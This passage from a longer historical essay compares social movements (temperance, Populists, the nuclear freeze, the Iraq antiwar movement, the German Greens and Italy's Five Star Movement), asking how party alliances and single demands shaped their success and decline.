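The Woman's Christian Temperance Union took on many causes under Frances Willard, its president from 1879 to 1898, and adopted the motto "Do Everything". Its dozens of departments worked on prisons, kindergartens, the eight-hour day, the age of consent and votes for women, the cause that brought it into alliance with the suffragists. Local branches could choose the work that suited them. This made the Union a good place for women to learn politics when they had few others. Largely because of its campaigns, every state required schools to teach children about the dangers of alcohol by the early 1900s.

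But the Union's broad agenda made it less united. Willard tied it to the Prohibition Party, and a group led by the Iowa lawyer J. Ellen Foster, a loyal Republican, left in 1889 to form a non-partisan rival. After Willard's death the Union focused more on alcohol, and the Anti-Saloon League took the lead in Congress and the state capitols.

Willard's choice was defensible. Most of the Union's members could not vote, so they could not have threatened Herrick as the League did. Someone who wanted prison reform as well as prohibition also got more from the Union than the League would have offered. The League was better at passing one law, but the Union was trying to change how Americans treated women and children, which no single law could have achieved.

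### When the demand is met

A government can grant a single demand in a weaker form and leave its supporters with little argument. In 1934 the Townsend Movement began campaigning for a pension of $200 a month for Americans aged 60 or over, funded by a sales tax. The next year Congress passed the Social Security Act. The movement helped bring this about, as *The Outcomes of Social Movements* notes, but did not win its own plan. The first regular monthly pensions, in 1940, averaged about $22 and went to people aged 65 or over.

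Success can also end the organisation. The Anti-Corn Law League suspended its work in July 1846, within weeks of repeal, and revived only briefly, in 1852. Its leaders, Richard Cobden and John Bright, went on to campaign for peace and a wider franchise. They could not count on the League's donors to follow, because manufacturers who had paid to campaign for cheaper bread had not agreed to fund votes for their workers.

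The Anti-Saloon League stayed open after 1919 to defend Prohibition, but its income fell and its leaders disagreed over strategy. Wayne Wheeler, its chief lobbyist, wanted stricter enforcement, while others wanted to persuade the public through education. The League had no good way to deal with the bootleggers and gangsters who now supplied alcohol, and Citizendium attributes its decline partly to ignoring problems of this kind. Because the League had promised that Prohibition alone would cure so many problems, it was poorly placed to explain why they persisted.

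The League's opponents then borrowed its methods. The Women's Organization for National Prohibition Reform, which the Republican activist Pauline Sabin founded in 1929, asked only for repeal and supported candidates of either party. The Depression strengthened its case, because a legal liquor trade would bring jobs and tax revenue. Congress sent the repeal amendment to specially elected state conventions, the only time it has done so, and avoided the state legislatures, where the League's threats had worked best. Ratification took less than ten months and finished on 5 December 1933.

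The repeal of Prohibition let states decide again whether to ban alcohol, and many passed that decision back to their counties and towns. Mississippi kept its statewide ban until 1966, and some local bans are still in force.

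## What happens when a political party takes up the cause?

The Anti-Saloon League rewarded and punished candidates of both parties without joining either. Three other American movements came to depend on the Democrats: the farmers of the 1890s, the campaign for a nuclear freeze in the 1980s and the movement against the Iraq war in the 2000s. Each had too many supporters for a party to ignore comfortably. Each shrank within a few years of the Democrats taking up its cause, even though the Democrats lost the next election in two of the three cases.

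### The People's Party and silver

The People's Party, whose members became known as Populists, grew out of farmers' attempts to buy and sell on better terms. In the cotton South, a farmer typically got seed and food on credit from a merchant, who charged high interest and had first claim on the crop. The Farmers' Alliance, which began in Texas in the 1870s, set up cooperatives that bought supplies in bulk and sold members' cotton together. History Matters' *The Omaha Platform* traces the party to this cooperative movement. By 1890 the Alliance claimed more than a million members across the South and the Great Plains. In the South it admitted only white people, and Black farmers had their own Colored Farmers' Alliance.

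The cooperatives needed credit too, and banks would not lend them enough. The largest, in Texas, collapsed in 1889. The Alliance then asked the federal government to build warehouses where farmers could store their crops after the harvest, when prices were lowest, and borrow up to 80 per cent of the crops' value at 1 per cent interest. Only Congress could create this "subtreasury" system. In 1890 the southern Alliance helped elect dozens of Democrats who had promised to support its programme, but most did little for the subtreasury. Kansas farmers formed their own party that year and won five of the state's seven seats in the House of Representatives.

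The Kansas example encouraged others. According to Milestone Documents' *Populist Party*, an Alliance convention in February 1892 drew representatives of more than 20 minor parties. The convention agreed to found a national party, and the new People's Party held its first convention in Omaha, Nebraska, that July. Its platform called for a graduated income tax, public ownership of the railways, telegraph and telephone, a subtreasury "or a better system", and the unlimited coinage of silver. Separate resolutions supported the secret ballot, shorter working hours and the direct election of senators. The platform came out of several years of argument among the farmers themselves, whose Alliance conventions had been agreeing on most of these demands since 1889.

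Silver mattered because the dollar was worth a fixed amount of gold, which was scarce, and prices had been falling for years. A farmer who borrowed $100 when cotton sold for 10 cents a pound could repay it with 1,000 pounds of cotton. If the price fell to about 5 cents, as it had by 1894, the same debt took about 2,000 pounds, before interest. Coining silver freely would put more dollars into circulation and raise prices, which would help debtors at the expense of their creditors.

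James Weaver, the Populists' candidate for president in 1892, won more than a million votes, or about 8.5 per cent, and finished first in five states. The Democrats helped him in four of the five by running nobody against him, because they were weak there and wanted the Republicans to lose. This practice, in which two parties support the same candidate, is called fusion. In the South, where the Democrats were in power, they fought the Populists with fraud and violence.

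A depression began in 1893 under a Democratic president, Grover Cleveland, who defended the gold standard. The Populists won nearly 1.5 million votes in the 1894 elections. Their leaders scheduled their 1896 convention after those of both major parties, expecting both to choose gold and leave supporters of silver with no other party to vote for. The Republicans did choose gold and nominated William McKinley. The Democrats abandoned Cleveland and nominated William Jennings Bryan, a 36-year-old former congressman from Nebraska, on a platform of unlimited silver coinage.

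Bryan also took up other Populist ideas, but not public ownership of the railways or the subtreasury. Running their own candidate would divide the silver vote and probably elect McKinley, but endorsing Bryan would leave the Populists' voters little reason to remain Populists. Westerners who had worked with Democrats for years mostly favored Bryan. Many southerners, who had risked their livelihoods and sometimes their lives to leave the Democratic Party, wanted to keep to "the middle of the road", independent of both parties.

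The convention tried to satisfy both sides by nominating Bryan for president but replacing his running mate, the Maine shipbuilder and banker Arthur Sewall, with Tom Watson, a Populist from Georgia. The Democrats kept Sewall, so Bryan had two running mates, and he never formally accepted the Populists' nomination. He lost to McKinley by 271 electoral votes to 176.

Fusion brought the Populists some short-term gains. They won 22 House seats in 1896, the most they ever held, but only six in 1898. By 1900 the party had split over fusion, and the anti-fusion faction's presidential candidate won about 50,000 votes. The party last ran a presidential candidate in 1908.

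### Did fusion destroy the Populists?

Historian Lawrence Goodwyn's *Democratic Promise* (1976) makes the best-known case that it did. It argues that the movement depended on its cooperatives, where farmers taught each other how credit worked and came to want a different banking system. The silver campaign, partly funded by western mine owners, changed only what private bankers lent and left them in charge of credit. On this view, the Populists had given up their programme before the convention met, because they let the demand that was easiest to sell stand for all the others.

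The party's bargain looks even worse in hindsight. The Populists had given up their independence for a single demand, and that demand failed when the United States formally adopted the gold standard in 1900.

But several other things were also destroying the party. New gold from South Africa and the Yukon increased the supply of money after 1896, and farm prices rose without silver. Southern states took the vote away from nearly all Black men and many poor white ones. Other states banned candidates from appearing on the ballot under two party names, which made fusion harder. In North Carolina, the Populists had fused with the Republicans instead, and together they won the legislature in 1894. Their success frightened the Democrats, who ended the alliance with a white supremacist campaign in 1898, after which armed men overthrew Wilmington's elected government.

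Refusing Bryan probably would not have saved the Populist Party either. If a separate Populist ticket had helped elect McKinley, the party would have had to justify that to indebted farmers who wanted silver. The Prohibition Party kept its independence and usually got about 2 per cent of the vote or less.

More favourable accounts of the Populists focus on their programme. John Hicks argued in *The Populist Revolt* (1931) that much of it became law after the party had gone, and Lawyers, Guns & Money's *This Day in Labor History* (2012) similarly describes the Omaha platform as a list that reformers worked through over the next 30 years. Congress created postal savings banks in 1910. Constitutional amendments in 1913 allowed a federal income tax and established the direct election of senators. A 1916 law made it easier for farmers to borrow against crops in licensed warehouses, a less ambitious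 measure similar to the subtreasury. The railways, however, stayed in private hands, except during a period of federal control around the First World War.

The two views are less opposed than they seem, because fusion helped to end the party, while Bryan, who dominated the Democrats for the next 12 years, kept some of its ideas in national politics. The demands that survived were mostly those that middle-class city reformers could also support. The Populists were not solely responsible for the resulting laws, since reformers in both major parties had their own reasons to pass them. A farmer who joined the Alliance in 1889 to get cheap credit would have waited 27 years for the warehouse law.

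### A simple demand: the nuclear freeze

Randall Forsberg, an American arms control researcher, wanted the peace movement to ask for something that most people could accept. Several peace groups already favoured halting American production of nuclear weapons. In December 1979 Forsberg told them that most Americans would agree if they asked the Soviet Union to stop too. Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable* reported that Forsberg's goal "had to be simple, effective and bilateral". The resulting "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", published in April 1980, proposed that both countries stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the missiles and new aircraft that carried them.

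Lawrence Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* describes the nuclear freeze campaign's four-year plan to win over peace groups first, then larger organisations and the general public, before entering elections. Local activists in western Massachusetts did not wait, and put the freeze on the ballot in November 1980. It won in 59 of 62 towns. On the same day, Ronald Reagan won the presidency on a promise to build up American forces. Henry Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With* reports that the freeze passed in 30 of the 33 local communities that Reagan carried.

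To keep this broad appeal, the campaign turned down offers of office space from East Coast peace groups and set up its headquarters in St. Louis. In March 1982, 159 of the 180 Vermont town meetings that considered the freeze voted for it. On 12 June nearly a million people rallied in New York. That autumn the freeze won in nine of the ten states that voted on it, and in most of the cities and counties. Wittner estimates that these votes covered about a third of the electorate. The National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze* counts 25 victories in 28 ballots that November, and Wittner's larger total seems to include more local votes.

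The sociologist David Meyer argues in *How to Save the World* that changes in government policy explain such surges better than activists' choices do. Experts usually settle nuclear policy among themselves. When a government shuts some of them out, as Reagan's did, they appeal to the public, and previously obscure activists gain an audience. A simple demand then helps, because it fits on a placard and people can support it for different reasons. Some supporters of the freeze wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, while others had doubts about the freeze as a policy but hoped it would push Reagan into serious negotiations.

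Reagan opposed the nuclear freeze, saying it would keep the Soviet Union ahead. The Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* called the proposal a "false answer" to a real problem. Some supporters of arms control objected that a complete freeze would take years to negotiate and would not remove any existing weapons. These criticisms were reasonable, and the campaign usually replied that a freeze should come first and reductions afterwards.

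### How politicians changed the freeze

Politicians could oppose or support such a popular idea, but many instead supported something else with the same name.

| Text | What it asked for |
|---|---|
| Forsberg's Call, April 1980 | Both countries stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons |
| Kennedy–Hatfield resolution, March 1982 | Both countries "decide when and how" to achieve a freeze, then pursue reductions |
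| Jackson–Warner resolution, March 1982 | Reductions to equal levels first, then a freeze |
| House resolution, May 1983 | A freeze as an aim of arms talks, which would end if reductions did not follow in a set time |
| Democratic platform, July 1984 | Temporary halts to certain tests and new weapons during talks, leading to a full freeze |

Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, a Republican, were allies of the nuclear freeze campaign, but even their resolution changed an instruction to stop into one to decide when to stop. The Jackson–Warner version put cuts before the freeze, and Reagan endorsed it because it let him keep building weapons until the Soviet Union agreed to cuts. Maar found in the Reagan archives that one of Reagan's aides, James Cicconi, had advised the White House to adopt "freeze language". Cicconi wrote that without it, the administration would not co-opt "any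 significant part of the freeze movement".

In August 1982 the House voted 204 to 202 against a resolution calling for a nuclear freeze followed by reductions, and passed one calling for reductions followed by a freeze. After Democrats gained seats that November, it approved a freeze resolution by 278 to 149, but opponents had attached so many amendments that both sides claimed victory. The resolution was not binding, and some members who voted for it also voted to fund the MX, a new ten-warhead missile. They could tell some voters that they had supported the freeze and others that they had supported the missile. The Senate set the freeze aside in October 1983, by 58 votes to 40.

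In response, the campaign decided at its December 1983 conference to ask Congress to stop funding warhead tests and the testing and deployment of new missiles, as long as the Soviet Union stopped too. A member of Congress could not vote for both this and the MX missile. The clearer demand reduced the number of congressional supporters, according to the National Academies' account. Much of the earlier support had depended on the resolution having no consequences.

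In March 1983, meanwhile, Reagan offered the public a different way to feel safe when he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down incoming missiles. Maar thinks it took much of the campaign's momentum. Walter Mondale, the Democratic candidate in 1984, supported a freeze, but Reagan won 49 of the 50 states. The freeze had been popular for two years, but most people didn't choose a president based on it. The campaign merged with an older peace group in 1987, long after press coverage had fallen.

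Meyer explains this decline by arguing that a government can quieten a movement by looking capable of managing a problem, even if it doesn't solve it. By 1984 American officials were talking about negotiations instead of winning a nuclear war, and a supporter who had been frightened in 1982 could reasonably feel less need to give up a weekend for the movement. The concessions also let some of the experts and politicians who had turned to the public return to ordinary politics.

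### Did the freeze affect arms control?

Presidents seldom say that protesters changed their minds, so Meyer looks for changes in policy that are hard to explain without the protests. One example is that Reagan began saying in April 1982, five weeks after Kennedy and Hatfield introduced their resolution, that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Robert McFarlane, later the national security adviser, told Wittner that officials had seen the campaign as a threat to their weapons programme and possibly to Reagan's re-election. They set up a group from several departments to fight it.

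The campaign also seems to have strengthened Congress. In December 1982, Congress withheld money to produce the MX missile. *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan* (Cockburn and Ridgeway, 1983) called this the first time a modern president had lost such a vote on an important weapon. But Congress only delayed the money, and the United States eventually deployed 50 of the missiles.

The evidence is weaker for the treaties that came later. In 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, agreed to destroy all their medium-range ground-launched missiles. Reagan had first proposed giving up such missiles in November 1981, before the freeze had much national support, although large protests in Europe were already under way. Historians such as Paul Lettow argue that Reagan had always hated nuclear weapons. Wittner gives more weight to what Reagan told Secretary of State George Shultz in 1983,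 which was that if arms control remained an issue, perhaps he should propose to the Soviet leader at the time that they abolish nuclear weapons. The remark fits both accounts, because public pressure could have given Reagan a reason to act on what he already believed.

Gorbachev said his thinking had absorbed the demands of antiwar organisations and of scientists' and doctors' movements. He met their leaders and stopped Soviet nuclear tests for a time, as they had asked. But the Soviet Union could not afford the arms race, so he might have wanted arms control treaties anyway.

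The freeze campaign lost nearly every fight over the text of its own proposal, but it probably still made the world somewhat safer. It seems to have pushed Reagan to negotiate earlier than he otherwise would have, and Gorbachev then made an agreement possible. Wittner's conclusion that the campaign had secured its objectives by the early 1990s goes too far, since the United States was still putting new Trident missiles on submarines.

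### The movement against the Iraq war

In November 2006 the Democrats won control of both houses of Congress, largely because voters were unhappy with President George W. Bush and the war in Iraq. On 27 January 2007 an estimated 100,000 or more people rallied in Washington to press the Democrats to end the war. United for Peace and Justice, the largest antiwar coalition, organised the rally. It had paid staff and a budget of more than $1 million, and the following Monday it sent 1,000 activists to lobby Congress.

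That rally was one of the last of its size. Bush sent more troops to Iraq, and Congress passed a bill that tied money for the war to a timetable for withdrawal. When Bush vetoed it, Congress provided the money without the timetable. But the largest protests shrank from hundreds of thousands of people to thousands, and by 2009 to hundreds. By 2010 United for Peace and Justice had less than $100,000 and depended on volunteers.

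*The Partisan Dynamics of Contention* (2011), by Michael Heaney and Fabio Rojas, draws on interviews with 40 antiwar leaders and 5,398 surveys from 27 protests between January 2007 and December 2009, mostly in Washington, New York, Chicago and San Francisco. At each protest, surveyors spread out along one edge of the crowd and walked through it. Each picked a person as a starting point, counted five people on and invited the fifth to fill in a two-page form. This kept them from approaching only people who looked friendly. About 80 per cent of those invited agreed.

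Just over half of the antiwar activists were Democrats at the peak after the 2006 election, according to extracts in Econlib (2015) from the researchers' later book. *Did Obama's election kill the antiwar movement?* (2011), a University of Michigan news release, reports that Democrats fell from 37 per cent of protesters in January 2009, the month Barack Obama took office, to 19 per cent in November, while members of third parties rose from 16 to 34 per cent. Dislike of the Republicans made Democrats more likely to attend protests, while radical political attitudes had that effect on members of third parties.

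The wars had not ended. Obama had promised to withdraw from Iraq within 16 months but largely kept to a timetable that Bush had agreed with the Iraqi government, and the last troops left in December 2011. In Afghanistan, Obama increased the number of American troops from about 35,000 to 100,000. Bet On It's *Party in the Street and the Party in Their Heads* quotes Heaney and Rojas's finding that 1,530 American service members died there in Obama's first four years, compared with 630 in Bush's eight. The researchers concluded that people had stopped protesting because their party had won, regardless of whether it had adopted the policy they wanted.

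The protesters were not necessarily hypocrites, since Heaney and Rojas found that many still disliked the war but trusted Obama to deal with it, and turned to other causes such as health care. Reason's *How Partisanship Killed the Anti-War Movement* objects that they did not come back after the health care law passed in 2010. That objection is good for Afghanistan but weaker for Iraq, the war that had brought most people onto the streets, because most of the troops there had gone home by the end of that summer.

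### How much did the Democrats' departure explain?

The low of 19 per cent comes from a weak comparison. The only protest the researchers surveyed in November 2009 was a rally by the Black Is Back Coalition, a new group that opposed Obama from the left, and few loyal Democrats would have gone to it. But Reason reports that Democrats' share stayed around 20 per cent afterwards, so the evidence for a decline does not depend on that rally alone.

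A larger difficulty is that the crowd's make-up changed too little to account for the collapse. If only Democrats had left during 2009, a crowd of 100 people with 37 Democrats would have shrunk to about 78 by the time Democrats were 19 per cent of it. The actual rallies shrank far more over the whole period. Suppose a rally of 100,000 people, half of them Democrats, gives way to a rally of 1,000, a fifth of them Democrats. The number of Democrats falls from 50,000 to 200 and the number of others from 50,000 to 800, so Democrats leave at a higher rate but nearly everyone else leaves too.

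Some of the others probably left because the Democrats had left. A coalition that loses its largest organisations also loses donors, mailing lists and people to book the buses. Fewer people will travel to a march they expect to be small. Heaney and Rojas found that the broad coalition broke into smaller and more radical ones, which would have put off moderates who belonged to no party. Their surveys cannot separate these effects from ordinary exhaustion, because the surveys covered only people who turned up.

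Heaney and Rojas (2015), in *Social Movements in a Polarized America*, accept that activists were burning out after years of protest and that money was scarce after the financial crisis. Rojas (2015), in *Party in the Street*, responds to the suggestion that the recession was to blame by noting that the decline began earlier and that partisans were more likely than others to leave. Both points are sound, but party loyalty explains who left first better than it explains why so few people stayed.

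Later research supports the idea that hostility to the other party brings people to protests. PsyPost's *Study finds partisan hostility drives protest participation in the United States* reports research by Warner, who found that this hostility predicted attendance at climate protests better than concern about the climate did. For Black Lives Matter and Tea Party protests, it explained about half as much as people's views on policy did. Simply being a strong Democrat or Republican made little difference. This suggests that a movement can lose people who still care about its cause when an election removes the politicians they were angry with.

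Opponents of the Vietnam War behaved differently, and many marched against Lyndon Johnson, a Democratic president. In UConn Today's *Study*, Warner suggests that party divisions mattered less then because the parties overlapped, with conservative Democrats in the South and liberal Republicans in the North. Young men in the 1960s also faced the draft, so a new president could not reassure them until he changed their chances of going to war.

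### What the party gives and takes

In all three cases, the Democrats offered the movement something it could not easily get alone. Bryan gave the Populists a chance at the presidency, Kennedy gave the freeze campaign a vote in Congress, and the Democrats who won Congress in 2006 gave antiwar activists sympathetic committee chairs. In return, the party needed a version of the demand that its other voters would accept. Those voters would more readily accept free silver than public railways, a freeze at some future date than cancelling the MX missile, and a withdrawal timetable than cutting off money to troops in the field.

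This can happen without anyone betraying the movement. If 60 per cent of a congresswoman's district supports a freeze and its largest town has a missile factory, she has good reason to vote for a resolution that doesn't affect the factory. The movement's leaders also have reasons to accept the resolution, because their members have waited years for a victory and newspapers will report it as one.

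Members then begin to leave, for various reasons. Democrats left the antiwar movement after their party won. Populists drifted back to the two main parties after Bryan lost, since their own party had told them the Democrat was the best choice. Freeze supporters saw less danger once both parties promised arms control. Those who stay tend to be the people with the most ambitious demands, and they find it harder to attract newcomers.

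A party also has less reason to keep its promises if it knows the movement's supporters will never vote for anyone else. The Anti-Saloon League avoided this problem by persuading churchgoing Republicans to vote for a Democrat. In 2010, by contrast, Democratic leaders knew that most antiwar Democrats would not vote Republican.

### When this counts as success

One test is whether the milder measure reduced the harm that people were protesting. Meyer gives the example of the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The powers that signed it moved their tests underground, and the number of tests rose. Within the same movement, a parent who had joined because fallout was getting into milk had won something important, while a campaigner who wanted to end the arms race had seen it become harder to oppose.

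By this test, the freeze was a partial success if it brought forward negotiations that led to fewer missiles. The Populists did much worse on farm credit than on the income tax and the direct election of senators. The antiwar movement has the weakest claim to success. It may have helped the Democrats win in 2006. The troops did leave Iraq, but largely on Bush's timetable.

It also matters what the antiwar movement could have achieved without the Democrats. Occupy Wall Street, the 2011 protest against economic inequality, kept its distance from the party, and only 30 per cent of the activists Heaney and Rojas interviewed there were Democrats. Occupy's members rejected support from the progressive group MoveOn and shouted down the Green Party's Jill Stein at one camp. This protected their independence but narrowed their support. Heaney and Rojas thought working with the Democrats had still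 probably been the antiwar movement's best option. Good Authority's *What happened to the antiwar movement* also says the lesson of their book is not simply to avoid parties, noting that the Tea Party was closer to a major party than Occupy or the antiwar movement and had the most success.

A concession is worth more if someone remains to defend it. The freeze campaign's merger produced an organisation now called Peace Action, which still lobbies against nuclear weapons. Meyer advises movements to plan for quiet periods and to claim modest victories, because otherwise officials will take the credit and supporters will remember only the larger demand that failed.

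Heaney and Rojas suggest that the antiwar movement could have challenged more Democrats in primaries, raised money from people who were not Democratic donors, and warned its supporters that they would still need to protest after an election victory. Such a warning would probably have helped the least, because the main antiwar organisations stepped up their efforts in 2007 and 2008 and their supporters still stopped protesting. Separate funding would not have brought those supporters back either, but it could have paid a small staff to keep working while Obama was deciding how many troops to send to Afghanistan.

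## Can left and right stay in one organisation?

A movement can avoid depending on an established party by founding its own, but the new party then needs a policy on everything parliament votes on. When West Germany's Greens founded their party in January 1980, its members ranged from conservatives to communists. The same kinds of people had worked together for years against a nuclear power station, but by the end of June the leading conservative had left the party with his supporters.

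### Winegrowers and students at Wyhl

In the early 1970s the state government of Baden-Württemberg planned a nuclear plant near Breisach, on the upper Rhine. Two friends, the electrician Dieter Berstecher and the winegrower Günter Sacherer, took weather reports around the nearby wine villages and explained that steam from the cooling towers would form fog and block the sun, so the grapes would lose the sugar that made the local wine valuable. Milder's *Lokaler Protest im Oberrheintal* reports that 1,021 of the 1,090 voters in Sacherer's village and 889 of the 891 in Berstecher's signed a petition against the plant.

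A Marxist group in nearby Freiburg complained that the farmers were writing moralising letters instead of attacking the government and the nuclear industry. Milder thinks the group had a point, since the government could have answered a complaint about vineyards by building somewhere else. In July 1973 the government did move the project, 20 kilometres downstream to the village of Wyhl. But the narrow complaint had recruited people who would never have joined a campaign against capitalism, and officials then gave them a wider complaint. At a hearing in July 1974, the presiding official skipped whole topics and left people waiting to speak. Opponents walked out, and some returned carrying a black coffin with "Democracy" written on it.

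That August, 21 citizens' initiatives from both sides of the Rhine (local groups that each pursued a particular complaint) threatened to occupy the site if building began. On 18 February 1975 about 300 people, most of them middle-aged farmers and winegrowers, occupied it, according to the Environment & Society Portal. Police removed them two days later with water cannon. Later that month, 20,000 to 30,000 people came to the site, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database, and a second occupation lasted about nine months. The authorities eventually dropped the plan.

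The state's Christian Democratic premier, Hans Filbinger, blamed outside agitators, but television viewers had seen police dragging away locals. In Dialogue Earth's *How Germany learned to hate nuclear power*, the protest researcher Dieter Rucht explains that officials had to take the demonstrators seriously because "they were the conservatives' own constituency". Eva Quistorp, a feminist from Berlin, recalled that the winegrowers first looked at her as if she were from another planet.

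The participants at Wyhl did not need to share a reason for opposing the reactor. The winegrowers were protecting their income, a communist organisation saw workers and peasants resisting capitalists, and the Young European Federalists admired the cooperation between French and German villages. Stopping the reactor would give all of them what they wanted at Wyhl, and none had to state a position on abortion or NATO. They had also spent years talking in village pubs before the occupation. Activists who tried to copy the occupation at Brokdorf and Grohnde, in northern Germany, had not done this and ended up in battles with better-prepared police, so a local target was not enough by itself.

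### Why rival green groups merged

Most citizens' initiatives did not want to become a party. According to Becker-Schaum's *Bürgerinitiativen und die Geburt der Grünen*, they feared losing credibility if they served a party's interests, and their national umbrella group declared itself neutral in elections. When the campaigner Helmut Palmer called a meeting in Tübingen in December 1977 to found a green party, three people came, two of them journalists (Landesbildungsserver Baden-Württemberg's *Gründungsmythos Wyhl*).

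Others had more success but founded several rival groups. The table uses results from Burns (2008), in *Green and Red between Tensions and Opportunities*, a history of the party's formation.

| State election, 1978 | List | Politics | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower Saxony | Green List for Environmental Protection | Mixed, moving left | 3.9% |
| Hamburg | Rainbow List | Left, with many communists | 3.5% |
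| Hamburg | Green List for Environmental Protection | Conservative | 1.0% |
| Bavaria | The Greens, an alliance of two small parties | Conservative | 1.8% |

The Hamburg conservatives said that "communists, queers and criminals" were running the Rainbow List. Neither the Rainbow List nor the conservatives' list won the 5 per cent of the vote needed to enter the state parliament. The federal parliament, the Bundestag, had a similar threshold.

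Suppose a left-wing list and a conservative one each have 3 per cent of the vote in a 500-seat parliament. Without a threshold, they would win about 15 seats each and have little reason to merge. With a 5 per cent threshold, they would win nothing separately and at least 30 seats together. Either can then deprive the other of all its seats by leaving, which gives both a strong reason to compromise. But if the left grows to 6 per cent, it can win seats without the conservatives, who lose most of their bargaining power.

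Public funding was another reason to merge. In March 1979 seven groups formed an alliance for that June's European election, according to the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung (2008), the Greens' political foundation. The alliance won 3.2 per cent and no seats, but it qualified for 4.5 million marks in public money, or about 5 marks a vote. Burns, drawing on the political scientist Herbert Kitschelt, explains that the alliance had to become a formal party to collect the money, which could pay for a national network that no regional group could afford.

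Many left-wing activists had refused to join the European campaign. *Gebrochene Perspektivlosigkeit* (Wilke, 2014) describes a movement worn out by struggles over nuclear power and squatted houses that it seemed to be losing. The European result made joining more attractive, as did the election of a green list to Bremen's parliament that October. By January 1980 at least 1,400 of the alliance's roughly 10,000 members came from left-wing groups and lists. The left and the conservatives now had a financial and electoral interest in staying together, but they had not agreed on a programme.

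### Gruhl against the left

The best-known conservative was Herbert Gruhl, a Christian Democratic member of the Bundestag who warned of ecological catastrophe in his 1975 book *The Planet Is Being Plundered*. He left his party in 1978 and founded Green Action Future, one of the two parties behind the Bavarian list.

The socialist Rudolf Bahro made the most ambitious argument for unity. He had reached the West in autumn 1979, after East Germany imprisoned him for a book criticising its government. At a preparatory congress that November, he said that red and green went well together. He thought that industrial growth threatened humanity's survival and that the quarrel between socialists and conservatives distracted both from the danger. But people who agree that an economy must stop growing can still disagree about who should have less.

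The German Greens held their founding congress in Karlsruhe on 12 and 13 January 1980. The German broadcaster DW lists veterans of the 1968 student movement, conservatives, animal rights activists and communists among those present. The delegates argued about whether members of communist organisations could also join the Greens. About 60 per cent wanted to forbid this, but founding the party required a two-thirds majority, so the other 40 per cent could block the founding. The delegates left the question to the state branches, founded the party by 875 votes to 53, and put off the programme until March.

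At the March congress in Saarbrücken, delegates agreed on environmental policies relatively easily. They argued bitterly over the left's other proposals, which included a 35-hour working week, gay rights, immigrants' rights, the decriminalisation of abortion, and the dissolution of both NATO and the Warsaw Pact. Gruhl called the draft a "socialist shopping list". Burns thinks it was closer to a list of what the women's, peace and other new movements wanted, which helps to explain why moderate delegates supported so much of it. Social issues made up 44 per cent of the final programme's text, and the environment 14 per cent.

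Both Gruhl's politics and his background counted against him. He had founded his own party from the top down and had never taken part in the protest movements, while the moderates and the left both wanted ordinary members to control the Greens. The left also had more practice at running congresses. In June one of the party's three leaders resigned over his past links with the extreme right. Electing Gruhl to replace him would have been an obvious way to placate the conservatives, but the delegates chose Dieter Burgmann, a factory council member. Gruhl and his supporters walked out and left the party.

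In January 1982 they founded the Ecological Democratic Party, with Gruhl as its leader. It still exists, with about 7,000 members, but has never won a seat in the Bundestag. Gruhl left in 1990, after a dispute over whether the party should rule out working with the far right.

The Greens won only 1.5 per cent in the federal election of October 1980, when many sympathisers voted for the Social Democrats to keep the hard-line conservative Franz Josef Strauss from becoming chancellor. In March 1983, after two years of protests against new nuclear missiles, they won 5.6 per cent and 28 seats. They had won seats without Gruhl, but they would have won none if an eighth of their voters had chosen another party.

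### Governing or refusing to govern

The factional fighting continued after the conservatives left. The "Realos" (realists) wanted to govern with the Social Democrats, while the "Fundis" (fundamentalists) thought this would make the Greens responsible for the policies they had been founded to oppose. The Fundis' fear was reasonable, because a party with 5.6 per cent of the vote would be a very junior partner. However, a party that small also could not close a nuclear plant while in opposition.

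Kitschelt's *The Logics of Party Formation* (1989), a comparison of Green parties in Belgium and West Germany, describes two ways of running such a party. Under the logic of constituency representation, the party's policies and organisation reflect the ideals of its activists. Under the logic of electoral competition, the party changes them to win votes and office. The Greens began much closer to constituency representation. Their members of parliament were supposed to hand over their seats to substitutes halfway through a term, so that nobody became a professional politician. The rule also replaced people just as they had learned the job, and the party abolished it in 1986.

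The Greens had already tested the argument about governing in two states. In Hamburg in 1982 they held the balance of power but would not compromise with the Social Democrats, who won an outright majority at a fresh election that December. In Hesse the Greens negotiated, and in December 1985 Joschka Fischer became the country's first Green environment minister. That coalition lasted only 14 months and broke up over a plutonium factory, so neither faction could claim to have been entirely right.

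The national party gave way in stages. In December 1984 it rejected any cooperation with the Social Democrats at federal level but let the state branches decide for themselves. Six months later it declared every option acceptable, from opposition to governing alone. Letting the branches decide worked better on this question than it had on communist membership, because Hamburg and Hesse could follow different policies, while the party could have only one national programme.

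Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *The History of Alliance 90/The Greens* records that the Greens' vote rose to 8.3 per cent in 1987. Defeat in December 1990, in the first election after reunification, then did much to settle the dispute. The 5 per cent threshold applied separately in the former East and West, and a party that passed it in either could win seats in both. The western Greens won 4.8 per cent in the west and lost all their seats. An alliance of East German Greens and civil rights activists won about 6 per cent in the east and entered parliament with eight members. The two Green parties had arranged to merge on the day after the election. If they and their eastern allies had run as one party, the western votes would have won seats too.

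At a congress in Neumünster in April 1991, the Greens shortened their chain of command and stopped requiring their national leaders to rotate. A motion to let people hold party office and a parliamentary seat at the same time fell nine votes short of the two-thirds it needed. Jutta Ditfurth, the best-known Fundi, left soon afterwards and founded a small party. The Greens joined the federal government in 1998. They helped pass a law to phase out nuclear power but also supported NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, which was very hard to accept for a party founded partly by pacifists.

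### Italy's Five Star Movement

The Five Star Movement tried to put off choosing between left and right for much longer. The comedian Beppe Grillo and the internet consultant Gianroberto Casaleggio founded it in 2009. It called itself neither left nor right, attacked the whole political class, and campaigned on subjects such as public water and the environment. Its members voted online on candidates and major decisions. While in opposition, it could attract people from both sides by rejecting all the established parties.

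| Election | Vote | The movement's position |
|---|---|---|
| General, 2013 | 25.6% | In opposition |
| General, 2018 | 32.7% | In opposition; largest single party |
| European, 2019 | 17.1% | Governing with the right-wing League |
| General, 2022 | 15.4% | Had since governed with the centre-left Democratic Party, then in a broad coalition |
| European, 2024 | 10.0% | In opposition |

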